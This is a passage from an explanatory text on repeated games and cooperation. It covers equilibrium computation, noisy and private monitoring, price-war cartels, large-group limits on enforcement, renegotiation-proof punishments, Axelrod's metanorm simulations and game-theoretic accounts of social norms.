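Borgs and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is also hard, even by methods that don't calculate minmax payoffs. They start from any two-player game and add a third player, the "kibitzer", who picks one of the two players and suggests a different action. If the suggestion would have raised that player's payoff in the original game, the player loses the amount of the improvement to the kibitzer. If it would have lowered the payoff, the kibitzer loses the difference to the player. The kibitzer can always avoid a loss by suggesting the action that a player was going to use anyway. The two players can keep the kibitzer from making a profit only by playing an equilibrium of the original game, where no suggestion would help. Anyone who could quickly find an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game could therefore also find one for the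 original two-player game, which computer scientists have strong reasons to believe is intractable in general. The result also covers approximate equilibria.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, reply that a slight change to the model removes the difficulty. They treat the players as computers that have limited processing time and can store information between rounds. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a computationally efficient method can then find an approximate equilibrium. The punishers can use encrypted messages to coordinate actions that the target lacks the computing power to predict.

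Both results concern general methods that must work for every game, including very large and contrived ones. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the harshest punishment is obvious and grim trigger takes one sentence to describe. Computation is therefore a minor obstacle to cooperation in these games compared with the need for players to observe each other's actions and expect the same equilibrium.

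## Punishment when actions are seen imperfectly

When players see every action, the threat of punishment deters cheating without lowering anyone's payoff, because nobody has to carry it out. If they see only a noisy signal, which is more likely to look bad when someone cheats, it sometimes looks bad even though everyone has cooperated. The players must punish anyway, since they would have no reason to cooperate if bad signals went unpunished. These punishments reduce the welfare gained from cooperation.

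### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. Demand also fluctuates in ways the firms can't observe, so a low price may mean that a rival overproduced or that demand fell. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price, then produce their one-shot equilibrium quantities for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

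A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, this risk is just large enough to stop every firm from overproducing, so all price wars result from weak demand. The firms know this but still can't ignore a low price, because overproducing would then carry no risk and no firm would restrict its output. The threat is credible because a price war is a return to the one-shot equilibrium.

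In a numerical example, Green and Porter suppose that firms check the price weekly, that it falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and that a price war lasts ten weeks. Normal periods then last 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars even though none of them ever cheats. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that American railways ran in the 1880s. In this model, price wars keep the cartel together, whereas economists had often interpreted such episodes as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some concluded that governments had no need to intervene.

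The firms can reduce the cost by colluding less ambitiously. Porter showed that under the best such agreement, they give up some profit in normal periods to have fewer or shorter price wars. But they can't punish only a suspected cheater, because they all sell at the same price.

### How much welfare the noise costs

We can calculate the loss exactly in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players don't observe each other's actions but see a shared signal that is either good or bad. The signal is bad with probability p if both cooperate and with a higher probability q if one of them defects. The players cooperate until they see a bad signal. They then use a shared random draw to decide whether to defect forever, which they do with probability φ. If v is the average payoff from this strategy,

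v = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ(1 − pφ)v.

A player who defects gains g today and raises the probability of punishment by (q − p)φ. Punishment costs v from the next period on, so defecting doesn't pay if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)φv.

Any punishment beyond what this condition requires is wasted, so in the best case the two sides are equal. Substituting into the first equation gives

v = 1 − g/(q/p − 1).

With g = 1, p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, the result is 2/3, so the players lose a third of the gain from cooperation. No equilibrium that always treats them alike gives them more.

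A defection makes a bad signal 30 percentage points more likely. To cancel out the gain of 1 from defecting, the punishment after a bad signal must therefore lower each player's payoff by 1/0.3, or about 3.33, measured in units of today's payoff. Players who cooperate still see a bad signal 10 percent of the time, so they lose an average of 0.33 per period.

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so more patience doesn't help. At δ = 5/6, the players must punish after every bad signal, and below that even this doesn't deter defection. At δ = 0.9 they need to punish after about 56 percent of bad signals, and at δ = 0.99 after about 5 percent. But more patient players also lose more whenever cooperation ends, and the two effects cancel exactly. If they observed actions perfectly, the same players could reach full efficiency at any δ of at least 1/2.

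The payoff depends on the ratio q/p, which measures how strongly a bad signal indicates cheating. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the payoff rises to about 0.97. If p rises to 0.2, the payoff falls to 0 because the punishments cancel the entire gain from cooperation. To recover the loss, the players need a better signal, a smaller temptation to cheat or a different kind of punishment.

### Moving value instead of destroying it

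The loss arises because a bad signal doesn't reveal who cheated, so both players suffer. Suppose instead that there are three signals, with these probabilities:

| | No alarm | Alarm about player 1 | Alarm about player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The total probability of an alarm is still 10 percent if both players cooperate and 40 percent if one defects, but now the player named in the alarm can compensate the other. The compensation must again be worth about 3.33 to deter defection. If both cooperate, each pays about 0.17 per period on average and receives the same amount, so the punishment no longer reduces total welfare.

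Players who can't pay each other money can transfer payoffs through their future play instead. After an alarm about player 1, player 2 could be allowed to defect on player 1 for a while. This lowers their combined payoff if an exploiter and a victim together earn less than two cooperators. But at δ = 0.99, a penalty worth 3.33 today changes the average payoff by only about 0.033. Patient players who aim for slightly less than full efficiency can therefore shift small amounts between them without lowering the total.

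Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full efficiency if the public signals meet certain statistical conditions. The central condition is that, for some combinations of actions, no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another.

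Wolitzky describes a version of the condition, called pairwise full rank, which requires that any deviation by either of two players changes the signal probabilities and that the players can statistically distinguish one player's deviations from the other's. If this holds for every pair at all efficient combinations of pure actions, patient players can sustain nearly any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium. A signal that is only good or bad does not meet the condition in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defection by either player has the same effect on the signal. With two players and two actions each, pairwise full rank requires at least three possible signals.

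The theorem does not require very informative signals. If defecting raised the probability of an alarm only from 5 to 5.1 percent, the condition would still hold, but the penalty would have to be worth 1,000 times the gain from defecting. The theorem applies only when δ is high enough to make such a penalty possible, so when signals are poor, δ may have to be extremely high.

### Testing for cheating

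Fudenberg and colleagues show that good equilibria exist, but players also need a workable rule for when to punish. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) proposes using statistical tests. In its model, players agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, and they see one another's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Each player's record is tested against the agreement, and as soon as any record fails, everyone switches permanently to a one-shot equilibrium. Anti-doping authorities similarly track an athlete's biological measurements and impose sanctions once the measurements make clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely.

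The first version of the test keeps a running score for each player, starting at 1. In every period, it estimates from past behaviour how likely the player's latest action was, divides this by the agreed probability of that action and multiplies the score by the result. Suppose two players have agreed to cooperate 90 percent of the time and want at most a 5 percent chance of ever punishing by mistake, however long the game lasts. They punish when a score reaches 2/0.05, or 40. The score of a player who always defects goes from 1 to 5, then 33, then 250, so it passes the threshold for punishment after three periods.

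However, a player with a good record can defect repeatedly before being punished. A player who has defected in exactly 100 of the first 1,000 periods, as agreed, could then defect more than 40 times in a row before the score reached 40. Capitaine and colleagues therefore guarantee only an approximate Nash equilibrium, and only against players who choose one set of probabilities and stick to it.

The second version divides the game into batches and tests each one separately, so that earlier good behaviour can't hide new cheating. It handles every kind of deviation and is approximately subgame perfect, except after rare histories. But it doesn't cap the risk of a mistaken punishment over the whole game. Longer batches make false alarms rarer but also give a cheater more time before the next test.

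Both versions can bring patient players close to their target payoffs even though the punishment hurts everyone. This is consistent with the loss formula, which applies to exact equilibria. Under test-then-punish, players can gain a little by deviating but are assumed not to bother.

### When each player sees something different

All these strategies rely on a public signal, from which all players learn at the same time that punishment is due. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal. Stigler's classic example is a group of firms that can offer customers secret discounts. A firm can't see its rivals' discounts and has to infer them from its own sales, which may also fall by chance.

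A player who privately sees a bad signal doesn't know what the others have seen. If the player expects them to have cooperated, the signal is probably a mistake, and punishing could look like cheating and provoke retaliation. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes and the threat disappears. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) explains that when the signals are independent, cooperation typically requires players to randomise. In some equilibria, for example, players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to react to their signals.

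Sugaya proved a folk theorem for private monitoring in 2022. As Capitaine and colleagues summarise it, players review each other's behaviour over long phases and use their actions as coded messages to coordinate punishments. So private signals need not prevent patient players from reaching efficiency, but these strategies are far more complicated than grim trigger.

### Why noise is worse in large groups

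As with perfect observation, a larger group doesn't necessarily need more patience if its members learn only whether anybody defected. They can still play grim trigger, so any member's defection is certain to end cooperation.

This stops working once individuals make mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 people intends to cooperate but accidentally defects 1 percent of the time. The chance that nobody defects is about 0.004 percent. The signal is almost always bad, so one person's decision to defect hardly affects it.

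A better one-bit signal would indicate whether the number of defections exceeds a cutoff near the expected number. In a group of N people, one person then affects the signal with probability roughly 1/√N. That person can lose at most the whole future benefit of cooperation, which is proportional to 1/(1 − δ), so incentives must vanish if (1 − δ)√N grows without bound. Several earlier anti-folk theorems, which state conditions under which repetition supports almost nothing beyond short-sighted play, rely on this kind of argument.

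Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, proved a stronger result. If the signal carries K bits of information, incentives vanish when

(1 − δ)N/K

grows without bound. The result assumes that everyone's behaviour is subject to at least a minimum amount of noise and that payoffs stay within fixed limits. It covers private as well as public signals and all Nash equilibria. For 10,000 players with δ = 0.99 and a one-bit signal, the expression in the older condition, (1 − δ)√N, is only 1, while the new one is already 100.

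To see why the ratio of players to bits matters, suppose the group can inspect K randomly chosen members per period. Each member is inspected with probability K/N, so the penalty for a detected defection must be about N/K times as large as it would be if everyone were inspected. The group can impose such a penalty only if members value the future enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such inspections can sustain cooperation if (1 − δ)N log(N)/K is small enough. Apart from the logarithm, this condition matches their impossibility result.

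How restrictive the condition is depends on what people observe. A market price, the pollution level of a shared lake or a team's total output does not become more detailed as more people join, so groups that rely on such a signal must be more patient as they grow. By contrast, a marketplace that records a separate rating for every seller collects more information as it grows, so the number of bits per player can stay constant.

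The theorem limits the average incentive in the group, so a few members can still have strong incentives. Suppose one seller serves thousands of buyers and delivers the wrong quality by accident 10 percent of the time. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so a one-bit signal about the quality the seller delivers is enough. With g = 1, p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the loss formula gives a payoff of 7/8. The seller and the buyers can sustain this payoff at any δ above about 0.59, however many buyers there are.

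### Collective and individual penalties

Penalties that fall on the whole group do far worse. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when all players are rewarded and punished together, 1/(1 − δ) must grow almost exponentially with group size, even if the group sees exactly what each member did.

The loss formula helps explain the result. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to each player, defecting gains 1, and everyone accidentally does the opposite of what they intend 10 percent of the time. Two players can punish after a bad signal, which means that at least one of them appears to have defected. The probability of a bad signal is 0.19 if both intend to cooperate and 0.91 if only one does, so the formula gives each player a payoff of about 0.74.

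Among 100 players, about 10 will defect by accident in any period. If the group punishes whenever it sees 11 or more defections, it does so in about 42 percent of periods. A deliberate defection raises the probability of punishment by only about 11 percentage points. A penalty large enough to deter defection would reduce each cooperator's payoff by an average of almost 4 per period, much more than cooperation is worth.

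The group could avoid most false alarms with a higher cutoff. To keep the loss down to a third, it would have to punish only when at least 44 of the 100 appear to have defected. But the probability that one person's choice determines whether the group punishes then falls to about 5 in a billion billion. The penalty would have to be about 2 × 10¹⁷ times the gain from defecting, which no realistic level of patience makes possible.

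Suppose the group inspects one random member per period and penalises only that member if they defected. A deliberate defection raises the probability of being penalised by 0.8 percentage points, so the penalty must be 125 times the gain from defecting. At δ = 0.999, the penalty lowers the offender's average payoff by about 0.125, and the other members can receive what the offender loses. Inspecting one person in a hundred works far better than watching everybody and punishing them all.

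Sugaya and Wolitzky see the same pattern in large cartels. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers monitors the individual sales of its more than 7,000 producers, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines and ultimately the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that fear of a general price war makes these producers comply.

### How people cooperate under noise

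Most laboratory experiments on noise have studied pairs of players. In an experiment that Aoyagi and Fréchette published in 2009, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw only a noisy number that depended on both players' choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that many still cooperated, and that cooperation in the first round was about as common as with perfect observation. But cooperation and earnings fell as the noise increased, as the highest symmetric equilibrium payoff does in theory.

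Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber used a different kind of noise in 2012. In most of their treatments, a computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8, and both players then saw the resulting actions. Even when both players intend to cooperate, at least one choice is reversed in 23 percent of rounds. Under grim trigger, cooperation would therefore end after about four rounds on average, in a game with an expected length of eight.

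Most participants were more tolerant. Some waited for two or three apparent defections before they punished, and others returned to cooperation after a while. Lenient or forgiving strategies that begin with cooperation accounted for 47 percent of behaviour without noise and 74 percent with it. This is consistent with the loss formula, since patient players do best when they let most bad signals pass. But too much tolerance would make cheating profitable.

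Noise did not lower earnings in this experiment, nor in a later one in which Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette showed both players a separate signal about each player's choice. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, where noise did lower earnings, both players saw the same single number. Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti also used a single signal, which showed only whether a joint project had succeeded. Many pairs began by cooperating, but far fewer were still cooperating at the end. This fits the theory, which predicts a larger loss when a signal doesn't identify the cheat. But the experiments also differ in their payoffs and procedures, so we can't be sure that the type of signal explains the results.

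People can also cooperate when their signals are private. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared perfect, public and private monitoring in otherwise equivalent games in which the noisy signals were wrong 10 percent of the time. In the last four games, 65 percent of participants cooperated in the first round under perfect monitoring, 73 percent with public signals and 61 percent with private ones. Less accurate private signals can reduce cooperation. Matsushima and Toyama found that 78 percent cooperated in the first round when signals were 90 percent accurate, but 44 percent did when they were 60 percent accurate. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43 percent would have cooperated in a one-shot game with the same payoffs, so the poor signals may have eliminated the benefit of repetition.

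*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combines data from 71 studies of public goods games and 18 studies of competing firms, all using games with a fixed number of rounds and more than two players per group. In the public goods games, people who saw what each member had contributed gave about 6 percentage points more of their endowment, after adjusting for group size and the return on contributions. Seeing only the group's total made no clear difference.

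Information about each member's earnings had the opposite effect, lowering contributions by about 12 percentage points. It also reduced collusion between firms. The theory of monitoring doesn't predict this for the public goods game, because players who know the rules can work out everyone's contributions from their earnings. The studies compared differ in other ways, so some of the effect may have other causes. But Fiala and Suetens found no effect of earnings information in the first round, before anyone had seen earnings. This fits one of their proposed explanations, that players gradually imitate the highest earner, who in a public goods game is the person who contributes the least.

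## Whether a threatened punishment would be carried out

Even players who see a defection clearly may decide not to punish it. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player gains by abandoning a punishment alone, but the players may gain by abandoning it together. For example, after a defection under the stick-and-carrot strategy at δ = 0.4, one period of mutual P leaves each player with an average payoff of −0.8. If they skipped the punishment and resumed cooperating immediately, each would get 1. But players who expect the punishment to be skipped are no longer deterred from defecting.

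The chance to talk can therefore make players worse off. Ray (2006), in lecture notes on renegotiation, shows this with a two-round game like the earlier one. Players cooperate in the first round because a deviation would move them from a good one-shot equilibrium to a bad one in the second. If they can talk between rounds, they will agree on the good equilibrium whatever has happened, so nothing deters a deviation in the first round.

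### Renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin turned this worry into a formal condition. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation it prescribes after one history gives both players more than the continuation it prescribes after another. Otherwise, players who had reached the worse continuation could agree to switch to the better one, which they already consider credible. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

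Grim trigger fails this test because each player gets 1 before a defection and 0 afterwards. The price wars in Green and Porter's model also fail, and the firms in that model know that nobody cheated. Permanent defection passes because it has only one continuation. An equilibrium that passes therefore has believable threats but may still have a bad outcome.

One objection is that players who excuse a defection today may no longer believe in tomorrow's threats, which gives them a reason to carry out a costly punishment. Under a different test, which Pearce proposed in 1987, players abandon a continuation only for an alternative that would never leave them as badly off, even during its own punishments. Farrell and Maskin report that the welfare loss from this form of renegotiation vanishes as players become very patient.

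### Making the offender compensate the victim

A victim who gains from a punishment will refuse to call it off. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that such punishments are possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest one, the offender cooperates for one period while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the offender defects during the punishment, it starts over.

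With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the offender gets −1 for one period and 1 afterwards, for an average of 0.8. The victim gets 2 and then 1, for an average of 1.1. Forgetting the defection would give the victim only 1, so the offender can't talk the victim out of the punishment.

The strategy has to meet two conditions. A player who defects on a cooperator gains g today and gets −ℓ instead of 1 tomorrow, so defecting doesn't pay if

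g ≤ δ(1 + ℓ).

The offender must also prefer repenting to defecting forever, which is worth 0 against a victim who keeps defecting. Repenting has an average value of −(1 − δ)ℓ + δ, and this is at least 0 if δ ≥ ℓ/(1 + ℓ). Together, the conditions require

δ ≥ max(g, ℓ)/(1 + ℓ).

With g = ℓ = 1, the threshold is 1/2 for both grim trigger and the punishment that survives renegotiation, so the latter requires no more patience. With g = 1 and ℓ = 3, its threshold rises to 3/4, while grim trigger's stays at 1/2. A less patient offender would rather give up on cooperation than take the larger loss from repenting.

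Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme disproved this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible, individually rational outcome, good or bad, with punishments that benefit the punisher.

Farrell and Maskin also propose a stronger condition, which rules out an equilibrium if both players would at some point prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof one. For very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, only Pareto efficient payoffs meet this condition. So if these players always moved to the best credible agreement available, the game would have no inefficient equilibria.

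### Games in which renegotiation does harm

In other games, it can be hard to hurt the offender without also hurting the victim. Farrell and Maskin show that patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if each player can be punished in a way that keeps the offender below the agreed payoff, however well the offender responds, and gives the victim at least as much as agreed. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found and corrected a faulty step in their proof, so the result stands.

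The two petrol stations struggle to find such a punishment. A price war hurts both. If the victim instead charges a fixed price that earns it a profit, the offender can undercut it slightly and take almost all of that profit. The victim can avoid this only by randomising its price. Farrell and Maskin calculate that even then, efficient collusion can last only if each firm gets almost a third of the joint profit, which for the petrol stations is about 8 out of 25. An equal split meets this condition, but a split of 20 and 5 doesn't, however patient the stations are. In a similar example where firms choose quantities instead of prices, each firm needs only a little more than a ninth of the profit.

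These calculations assume that each firm can find out afterwards how the other randomised, not just which price it charged. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, give an example in which dropping this assumption, so that players see only each other's actions, eliminates every efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

Renegotiation can even remove all the benefits of repetition. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 if they tie. By taking turns winning, patient players could get about 1/2 each, compared with 1/3 in the one-shot equilibrium. But under any punishment, the offender can get at least as much as the punisher, so only the one-shot payoffs survive renegotiation. Such games are exceptional, though. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves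 that for almost any choice of payoffs in a two-player game, patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof.

These results are less convincing for larger groups. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their conditions are the right ones for three or more players, because some members could renegotiate without the rest.

### Proposals that backfire

Renegotiation-proofness assumes that players will switch to a better agreement if they both consider it credible. But somebody has to propose the switch, and Safronov and Strulovici show that this can be risky. In their example, two co-workers, Ann and Bob, each get an average of 0.5 and could get 1 each by cooperating. Suppose both expect that if Ann proposes cooperating and Bob rejects the proposal, he will get 2 and she will get 0 from then on. Bob will reject the proposal, so Ann is better off not making it. Bob has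 the same reason not to make a proposal to Ann.

In one model, one of the two players may get a chance at the end of each period to propose a new way of playing. If the other accepts, they adopt it. If the other rejects it, what happens next can depend on who proposed what, but whatever follows must also withstand further proposals.

When players are patient and can make proposals very often, the model sets a floor under each player's payoff. Ann's floor is her payoff in the outcome Bob likes best among those that give both players at least their minmax payoffs. Any feasible payoffs above both players' floors can persist. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, Bob's favourite such outcome gives him 1.5 and Ann 0. The floors therefore equal the minmax payoffs, so frequent proposals rule out almost nothing.

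If both players like the same outcome best, however, only that outcome remains possible. Two friends who want to meet at one of two cafés are an intermediate case. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at the first, 1 and 2 if they meet at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. Each friend's floor is 1, so they can't remain in the equilibrium where both choose at random and get 2/3 each. But they can still get stuck just above 1 each, even though alternating between the cafés would give them about 1.5.

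Inefficient norms thus survive more easily when people's interests conflict. Letting players pay each other can also help these norms survive, because the players can then fine anyone who proposes a change and reward the person who rejects it. Safronov and Strulovici suggest that traditions may persist in a similar way, if people treat those who question a tradition as disrespectful and reward those who defend it. A norm's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is efficient, even among people who can freely discuss alternatives.

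If a larger group requires fewer votes to change its norm, fewer inefficient norms survive, but good ones also become less stable. Safronov and Strulovici construct games in which no norm can withstand every proposed change under simple majority rule.

The key question is whether a group can penalise people for making a proposal. Miller and Watson assume it can't, so play after a failed negotiation doesn't depend on who proposed what. Safronov and Strulovici explain that this assumption leads to efficiency if the players can also pay each other unlimited amounts.

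*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) models players who agree on efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to negotiate. Punishments last only until the next negotiation, and the players negotiate as often as they can without making deviations profitable. In some two-player games that require inefficient punishments, the model has essentially one outcome, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what they could gain by deviating. A player who finds a cheaper way to contribute to a joint project may then receive a smaller payoff, because withholding the contribution now saves them less.

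### Favours among friends

Sometimes a lack of trust leads to punishment without anyone having to choose to punish. Suppose a friendship is worth 10 to each friend in future favours, but a friend occasionally asks for a favour that would leave the person doing it 15 worse off. Two people with no other friends would refuse such a favour, since they would lose more by doing it than the friendship is worth.

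Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carla are all friends with one another, and that refusing a favour permanently ends a friendship. If Ann refuses to help Bob, she has only her friendship with Carla left to lose, so Carla knows that Ann would refuse her a costly favour too. That friendship therefore ends as well, and Ann loses 20 to save 15. Carla might like to forgive Ann, but she has no reason to believe any promise Ann makes.

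A ring of ten people, each friends with two neighbours, can sustain favours by the same logic, but a single refusal would then destroy all ten friendships, including those between people who know neither of the two involved. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, show that in networks that survive renegotiation and keep enforcement local, any two people who exchange favours must have a friend in common. When everyone faces the same costs and benefits, these networks consist of tightly connected groups that overlap like patches in a quilt, without forming larger loops. If Carla also belongs to a second trio, for example, Ann's refusal ends the friendships in the first trio but leaves the second intact.

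### Who has a reason to punish?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim can collect compensation. When someone free rides in a public goods game, everyone else is a victim, and punishing the free rider benefits the whole group but lowers the punisher's own payoff. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the punishment to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

Suppose in the four-person public goods game, each member can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else after seeing the contributions. If the three contributors each spend 2 tokens on punishing a free rider, the free rider gains 12 by not contributing and then loses 18. Even if one of them doesn't punish, the other two take 12 tokens, just enough to cancel the gain. In a single round, selfish players would all keep their 2 tokens instead of punishing, so nobody would contribute.

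Repetition can give them a reason to punish. Suppose everyone stops contributing forever if a member fails to punish. Failing to punish then saves 2 tokens today but costs 12 in every later period, so members will punish if

2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 12,

or δ ≥ 1/7. Without the option to punish, full contribution required δ ≥ 1/2. The group now needs less patience because a member saves much less by failing to punish than by failing to contribute. However, the threat isn't renegotiation-proof. All four members would have to give up 12 tokens per period because one of them had saved 2, and they would all prefer to overlook it.

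Fudenberg and Maskin's bonus for punishers also solves the free-riding problem, and the same rule applies to those who fail to punish non-punishers. But group members need to see who failed to punish, which can be harder than seeing who failed to contribute.

### Axelrod's simulations of metanorms

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied whether a norm of punishing those who don't punish defectors, which he called a metanorm, could sustain cooperation among agents that don't plan ahead. He simulated a population of 20 agents, in which an agent that defects gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the defector's by 9. Each agent has a boldness, which determines how readily it defects, and a vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. The most successful agents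 leave more offspring, with occasional random mutations.

Axelrod's five simulation runs of 100 generations had mixed results, and he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, which let agents also punish anyone they saw failing to punish a defector. Both kinds of punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by the same amount and depended on the same vengefulness trait. In all five new runs, boldness fell, vengefulness rose and defection became rare.

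Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, for a million generations each. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are unlikely to be seen. Others are then equally unlikely to notice a failure to punish, so agents that don't punish avoid the payoff loss from punishing and become more common. Eventually so few agents punish that defecting once again gives a higher payoff.

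A greater temptation to defect can make the norm more stable. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent defections exposed the agents that didn't punish.

The payoffs also favoured the metanorm. An agent could gain at most 3 per round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost of punishing non-punishers and the severity of that punishment by ten, the norm quickly collapsed.

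Galan and Izquierdo's own results also depend on details of the simulation. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) changed only how agents are copied when they all have the same score, which is common when nobody defects. Galan and Izquierdo had copied every agent twice and then removed half at random, so vengefulness could drift a long way by chance. When Mahmoud and colleagues copied each agent once, the norm collapsed in 13 percent of runs, down from nearly 70 percent. In shorter runs, it collapsed in about 80 percent of cases at a mutation rate of 0.5 percent and in none at 0.01 percent.

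Researchers also disagree about whether agents must be equally willing to punish defectors and non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo argue that without equal willingness, agents that cooperate but leave enforcement to others would probably take over. *The evolution of metanorms*, a replication that generally supported Axelrod's results, found that equal willingness was unnecessary.

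## What a social norm is and how it could raise welfare

Axelrod says a norm exists if people usually behave in a certain way and others often punish those who don't. Other writers define norms by what people expect of each other or by signals they share. The choice of definition determines how a norm could raise welfare.

We can compare the definitions by applying them to a rule against overgrazing. Two families share a pasture, and each family keeps either a small or a large herd each year. The rule is to keep a small herd. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, where keeping a small herd means cooperating and keeping a large one means defecting.

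### Norms as conventions and equilibria

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem, such as driving on the right. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do. If the families share the pasture for only one year, the grazing rule isn't a convention, because a family that expects its neighbour to keep a small herd does better with a large one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the main difference between conventions and social norms is that following a convention serves a person's immediate interest, while following a social norm hardly ever does.

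The rule comes closer to a convention if the families expect to remain neighbours. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and each family either follows grim trigger or always overgrazes. Their average payoffs are:

| | Family 2: grim trigger | Family 2: always overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Family 1: grim trigger** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0.2 |
| **Family 1: always overgrazes** | 0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Each family now wants to do what it expects the other to do, so they face a coordination problem. Each chooses a whole strategy, including how to respond to overgrazing, and not just a herd size.

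*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) uses "social norm" in this sense for communities whose members change partners over time. In such a community, a family that overgrazes next to one neighbour faces sanctions from others. Kandori's players are self-interested, so they impose sanctions only because doing so is part of an equilibrium. The economist Ken Binmore also treats norms as equilibria, which a society uses to settle on one of the many ways it could live together.

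Nobody in such a community has to believe that overgrazing is wrong. *Norms in Law and Economics* points out that third-party enforcement could in theory be a mere convention, which people follow without disapproving of the offender.

### Norms as conditional preferences

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives beliefs about right and wrong a larger role. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) explains that a family must know that the rule applies to its situation and must prefer to follow it if it believes that enough others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think the family ought to follow it too (a normative expectation). A family is not following a norm if it keeps a small herd because it can't afford more animals, or if it would show restraint whatever anyone else did or thought.

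Bicchieri also proposes a utility function for such preferences. It takes a player's material payoff and subtracts k times the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone else, where k measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. Suppose the rule requires restraint only towards a neighbour who also shows restraint. A family that breaks it leaves the neighbour with −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Both families then lose 2k in utility, which we can think of as guilt for the offender and resentment for the victim. With k = 1, the one-year game becomes:

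| | Family 2: small herd | Family 2: large herd |
|---|---|---|
| **Family 1: small herd** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **Family 1: large herd** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium even if the families never meet again. In general, this requires k ≥ g/(1 + ℓ), which is 1/2 here. But mutual overgrazing is still an equilibrium, and a family with k = 1 will keep a small herd only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its neighbour will too.

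The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the account of Brennan and colleagues, who say that a norm against overgrazing exists once a significant share of the villagers support the rule and a significant share know about this support. Their account doesn't require anyone to comply, so the norm could exist in a village where every family overgrazes.

### Norms as shared signals

In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) compares a norm to a traffic light. The light lets two drivers who meet at a crossing coordinate who goes first, though it isn't part of the game between them. In this kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal that suggests an action and does best by following it if the others follow theirs. Gintis calls the norm a "choreographer", a coordinating role that is missing from the folk theorem.

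Signals can help the families avoid fights over a particular patch of grass, although no signal can make restraint rational in the one-year grazing dilemma, where a family does better with a large herd whatever its neighbour does. Suppose the patch is worth 4 and each family can fight for it or give way. If both fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 5, so each averages −0.5. If both give way, they share the patch and get 2 each. When the families have no way to tell their roles apart, the only equilibrium is for each to fight with 80 percent probability, which gives each an average payoff of 0.4.

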